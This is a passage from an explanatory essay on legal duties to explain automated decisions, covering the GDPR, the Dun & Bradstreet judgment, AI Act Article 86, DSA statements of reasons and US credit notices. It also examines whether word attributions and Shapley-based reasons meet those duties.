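The word "solely" excludes many decisions. Nobody at the warehouse company read the 1,900 rejected letters, so the applicant's case qualifies, and the preamble to the GDPR gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. If a recruiter had seriously considered each letter along with its label, Article 22 would not apply. Buying the labels from another firm does not necessarily avoid the duty. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By the same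 reasoning, a vendor that sells "reject" labels to employers could owe the applicant an explanation.

Lawyers argued for years about whether Article 15(1)(h) entitled people to an explanation of decisions about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that it did not. The only explicit mention of a right to an explanation of a decision is in the preamble, which is not binding. The European Parliament proposed including the right in the binding text, but the proposal was dropped during negotiations. Wachter and colleagues also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about "the logic involved" as Article 15(1)(h), but for information that organisations give when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. They concluded that people were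 entitled to learn how a system works in general, but not why it made a particular decision about them.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that the information must be meaningful to the person who gets it, who is usually not an engineer, and should at least help that person use other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can separate an explanation of the system from an explanation of the decision, because a fixed model and a person's data together determine the result.

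### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice largely settled this argument on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court enforcing this finding then asked the Court of Justice what, in practice, the company had to tell her.

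According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union about its judgment, a woman whose credit a company had assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. The company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The judges added that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

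The company had also relied on trade secrets. The judges held that an organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. Arthur Cox adds that an organisation may also have to hand over data it has created about a person, such as her credit profile. Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial services to make its members aware of their duties in credit scoring.

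The judgment supports Selbst and Powles on the main point, since it requires an explanation of the individual result. But it applied Article 15(1)(h) to automated decisions, so it offers little to someone whose case a human really decided.

The case was not about text, and the press release does not mention scores for individual features, but its wording gives a fair idea of whether a list of highlighted words would meet the requirement. Suppose the warehouse company sends the applicant her own letter with "three years at home caring" in bold. If the highlights are accurate, she can learn from them which of her data mattered, but not how the company used them. She cannot see that the classifier learned from past recruiters' decisions, that it used only her letter, or that a high enough probability of "reject" ended her application without anyone looking at it.

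The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the highlights marked "licence" and "renewal" when the sentence about her father had determined the decision, the company would have described principles it did not apply, even if those principles looked sensible. A company that sends attributions without testing them therefore takes a legal risk. Sending a table of scores for every token would be no safer, because it would resemble the algorithm that the judges thought too hard to understand.

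A few sentences would probably come closer to what the judges want. The company could tell the applicant what text the classifier takes as input, what data it was trained on, and what happens as a result of its label. It could also tell her that without the sentence about her father, the probability of "reject" would have been 0.35 instead of 0.81.

### Counterfactuals as a remedy

The last part of that answer is a counterfactual, and the idea of using counterfactuals this way came partly from the critics of the supposed right. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested that organisations offer them, whether or not the GDPR required it, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. An organisation could do this without publishing its model, which reduces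 the conflict with trade secrets.

The judgment gives this proposal limited legal support. The judges held that information about different data "could" be appropriate, but they did not require it in every case or say that it was sufficient.

With text, the main weakness of the remedy is that the organisation chooses which counterfactual to give, and a long letter has thousands. Suppose the applicant's letter would also have passed if she had led a shift of twenty people instead of twelve. The company could truthfully tell her this without mentioning the sentence about her father. She would conclude that she needs more experience, when the counterfactual about her father would have given her grounds for a discrimination complaint. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that a provider can use the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations to pick the ones that are hard to contest.

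The company would have less choice if the applicant could propose the changes herself and see the new label. Each request would take only one run of the classifier. A regulator could also require the company to report the smallest deletion that changes the label, but someone would first have to define "smallest". In this letter, changing "twelve" to "twenty" is a smaller change than removing a sentence.

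A counterfactual about text also differs from one about a credit file because it is easier to act on. A customer who is told that she would have got a loan with an income €5,000 higher has to earn more money. The job applicant can delete a sentence in a second, although this doesn't change the three years she spent at home. Companies may resist giving such advice because it is so easy to follow, since applicants could pass it on until nobody mentioned caring for a relative. But if applicants can get around a classifier by leaving out a sentence that has nothing to do with the job, that is a reason to change the classifier.

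### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two changes to the GDPR that would affect these rights. The first would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The second would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who wants an explanation to bring a discrimination claim might then have to argue about her motives before getting one.

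These proposals are separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law the European Union adopted in July 2026. The Omnibus amends the AI Act but not the GDPR. It repeats that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so the change in the AI Act's timetable is no reason for an organisation to delay answering a request under Article 15 of the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the system's output, even when a recruiter considers the label and makes the final decision herself. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if it bought the system.

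The right has several limits:

- The system must be on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list, but Article 86 excludes them.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
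- Other EU or national law may create exceptions.
- Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, this probably sends people with fully automated decisions back to the GDPR.

Word scores could be part of such an explanation but not all of it, because they explain the classifier's label and the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the decision. If a recruiter saw the label "reject", read the letter herself and turned the applicant down because of the licence, then the licence was the main element of the decision, even if the sentence about the applicant's father had the highest scores. The scores also don't show whether the recruiter was free to overrule the label, or how often she does.

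When the right begins is less clear. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as the law firm Cooley explains. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, which is still the Act's general date of application under Article 113. None of the exceptions listed in Article 113 covers it. The postponement for high-risk systems applies only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus did not amend the text of Article 86.

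The date on which Article 86 applies is therefore settled, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The article requires a high-risk system, and Article 6(2), which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1 of Chapter III. A company could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that late technical standards are no reason to delay telling someone why she was turned down.

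The company has a better argument under the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed date of December 2027, the Act applies to those who operate it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Every hiring classifier now in use predates that date, so on a plain reading no private employer has to give an explanation under Article 86 yet, although the article is in force.

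The same provision will limit the right afterwards. A company that keeps its present classifier unchanged could remain outside the Act indefinitely, and the preamble to the Omnibus allows vendors to keep selling the same model on the same terms. The extent of this limit will depend largely on whether retraining a classifier on new applications counts as a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

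The Act requires organisations to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, but this duty is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until it applies, the applicant may not know that such a system was involved, and so may not know to ask for an explanation.

### Reasons for removing content

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes, hides or demotes a post, stops payments for it or suspends an account must tell the user why, even if she doesn't ask, as long as it has her contact details. The duty applies whether the service considers the content illegal or a breach of its own terms. Deceptive commercial content in large volumes, such as spam, is exempt.

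The statement of reasons must include the facts the service relied on, the legal or contractual rule it applied, and an explanation of why the content breaks that rule. The service must disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision, and tell the user how to appeal. On larger platforms, the user can complain to the platform itself, which may not decide the complaint by software alone.

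Platforms also send their statements, without the users' personal data, to a public database. In August 2026 the European Commission counted 3,714,634,412 statements from 365 active platforms over the previous 180 days, of which 42% were for fully automated decisions. That is about 20.6 million statements a day, including around 8.7 million for fully automated decisions. At that rate, platforms would send about 7.5 billion statements a year.

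Maynard shows in *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* that a few online marketplaces account for most of these decisions, and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. The numbers therefore don't measure how many opinions were deleted. Many decisions about listings may depend on prices, images or missing product details as well as text. The share of automated decisions for social media posts could be quite different from 42%.

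The database also suggests that many statements are not very informative. The most common ground in the Commission's count is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Users may receive more detail than the database records, but a statement that gave only this ground would hardly help them write an appeal.

Highlighted words could identify the passage at issue, which is one part of a statement of reasons, but not the rule or how the passage breaks it. Suppose a platform removes a post that calls immigrants parasites. Highlighting "parasites" shows the user where the problem is, but she might think that the platform bans the word in every context. The structured explanations that Calabrese and colleagues showed to Snapchat's moderators are closer to what Article 17 requires, because they labelled the role each phrase played in breaking the rule.

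Faithfulness matters less directly here than under the GDPR. If the post breaks the rule on dehumanising speech and a moderator judged it against that rule, the platform can give that reason even if its classifier had reacted mainly to an insult elsewhere in the text. When no human is involved, the platform relies only on the classifier's label. If the classifier responded to the insult in that case, a statement that cites "are parasites" would misreport the facts the platform relied on.

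At this scale, nobody checks the explanations that matter most to a user before she gets them. Reading six months' worth of statements at 11 seconds each would take more than 11 million hours. An appeal, though, can get a human to look at the user's own statement, at least.

### American credit notices

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions since it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. A lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send the customer an adverse action notice. In the notice, the lender must either state the principal reasons or tell the customer that she can ask for them within 60 days. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help customers correct errors or improve their applications.

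Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) provides an official interpretation. As Shanklin and colleagues recount, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the customer, and can choose its own method for selecting the reasons. In its official interpretation, the CFPB does not set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

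In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. In another circular, it warned about using the standard reasons on its sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in all. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its notice of withdrawal. The bureau had adopted a policy of generally not issuing guidance, and it may reinstate some of the documents after a review.

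Lenders' duties did not change, because the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation remain in force. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026, removing the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. It kept the required notices and the ban on treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. If anything, this makes accurate notices more important, because a customer who has to show that a lender treated her differently has few other clues to its reasons.

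Word scores come closer to meeting this duty than any of the other three. A notice is a short list of factors that doesn't explain how they worked, and the top few items of an attribution are roughly that. A lender that classified the written part of loan applications could in principle name the passages with the highest scores. But the list has to be accurate, and an attribution method that often misses the decisive word, as gradient times input did with BERT, would leave out a principal reason.

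A list of single words would also tell the customer little. Instead of giving "overdraft", "late" and "again" as three separate reasons, the lender would have to combine them into one, such as a history of missed payments. Someone would then have to decide which words belong together, and the combined reason may no longer correspond to anything the classifier computed.

### How one bank's researchers choose the reasons

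Lenders that use tables of financial data face the same task, and researchers at Wells Fargo have published a method for it. Shanklin and colleagues examine this method, by Nair and colleagues, for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the features into factors that a customer would understand. Several measures of past borrowing, for example, become "credit history".
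2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the customer's score and the reference's score among the factors, using Shapley values. The factors switch one by one from the reference's values to the customer's, just as words were added one by one to a text.
4. State the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the customer will fail to repay to the probability that she will repay. A higher score is worse for her.

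The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to a customer's score for each percentage point of income spent on debt, and subtracts 0.4 for each year of credit history. The customer spends 45% of her income on debt and has two years of history.

| Reference | Its debt share and history | Share of "debt" | Share of "short history" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved applicant | 40%, 6 years | 0.5 | 1.6 |
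| Very strong applicant | 15%, 8 years | 3.0 | 2.4 |

If the lender gives only one reason in its notice, the same model can correctly produce different reasons depending on whom the lender compares her with. The reason would be her short history if the comparison is with someone it only just approved, and her debt if it is with someone it approved easily.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports the first comparison. A notice explains why the lender refused the customer instead of approving her, and its educational purpose is to show her where she fell short of approval rather than of an ideal. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares customers with those at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference point, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

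The law is less helpful when factors act together. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit enquiries by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
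| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries, yet correcting either of the other two factors would help the customer more. If her score has to fall by 3.5 for approval, a single correction would be enough only if it were to one of the unnamed factors. If the record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

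Ranking factors by the second column of numbers would work in this case but fail when the model adds a single penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, each would score zero, like the words in the complaint classifier, where one of them is enough. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. They conclude that a lender using Shapley shares must justify letting the division of joint effects decide which reasons a customer hears, and the legal requirement to give the "principal" reasons does not provide that justification.

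Their analysis assumes that the model alone decides, and it compares the method with the wording and purposes of the law. It does not measure how often the method would mislead real customers or establish whether a court would find the method inadequate.

Both difficulties would be worse for a lender that classified text. Words affect a decision jointly far more often than items in a credit file do, and there is no obvious reference text to compare an application with. A lender can compute the average debt of customers it barely approved, but it cannot average their letters. The usual substitutes are an empty text or a row of placeholders, and comparing an application with either would not tell a customer how hers differed from one that the lender accepted.
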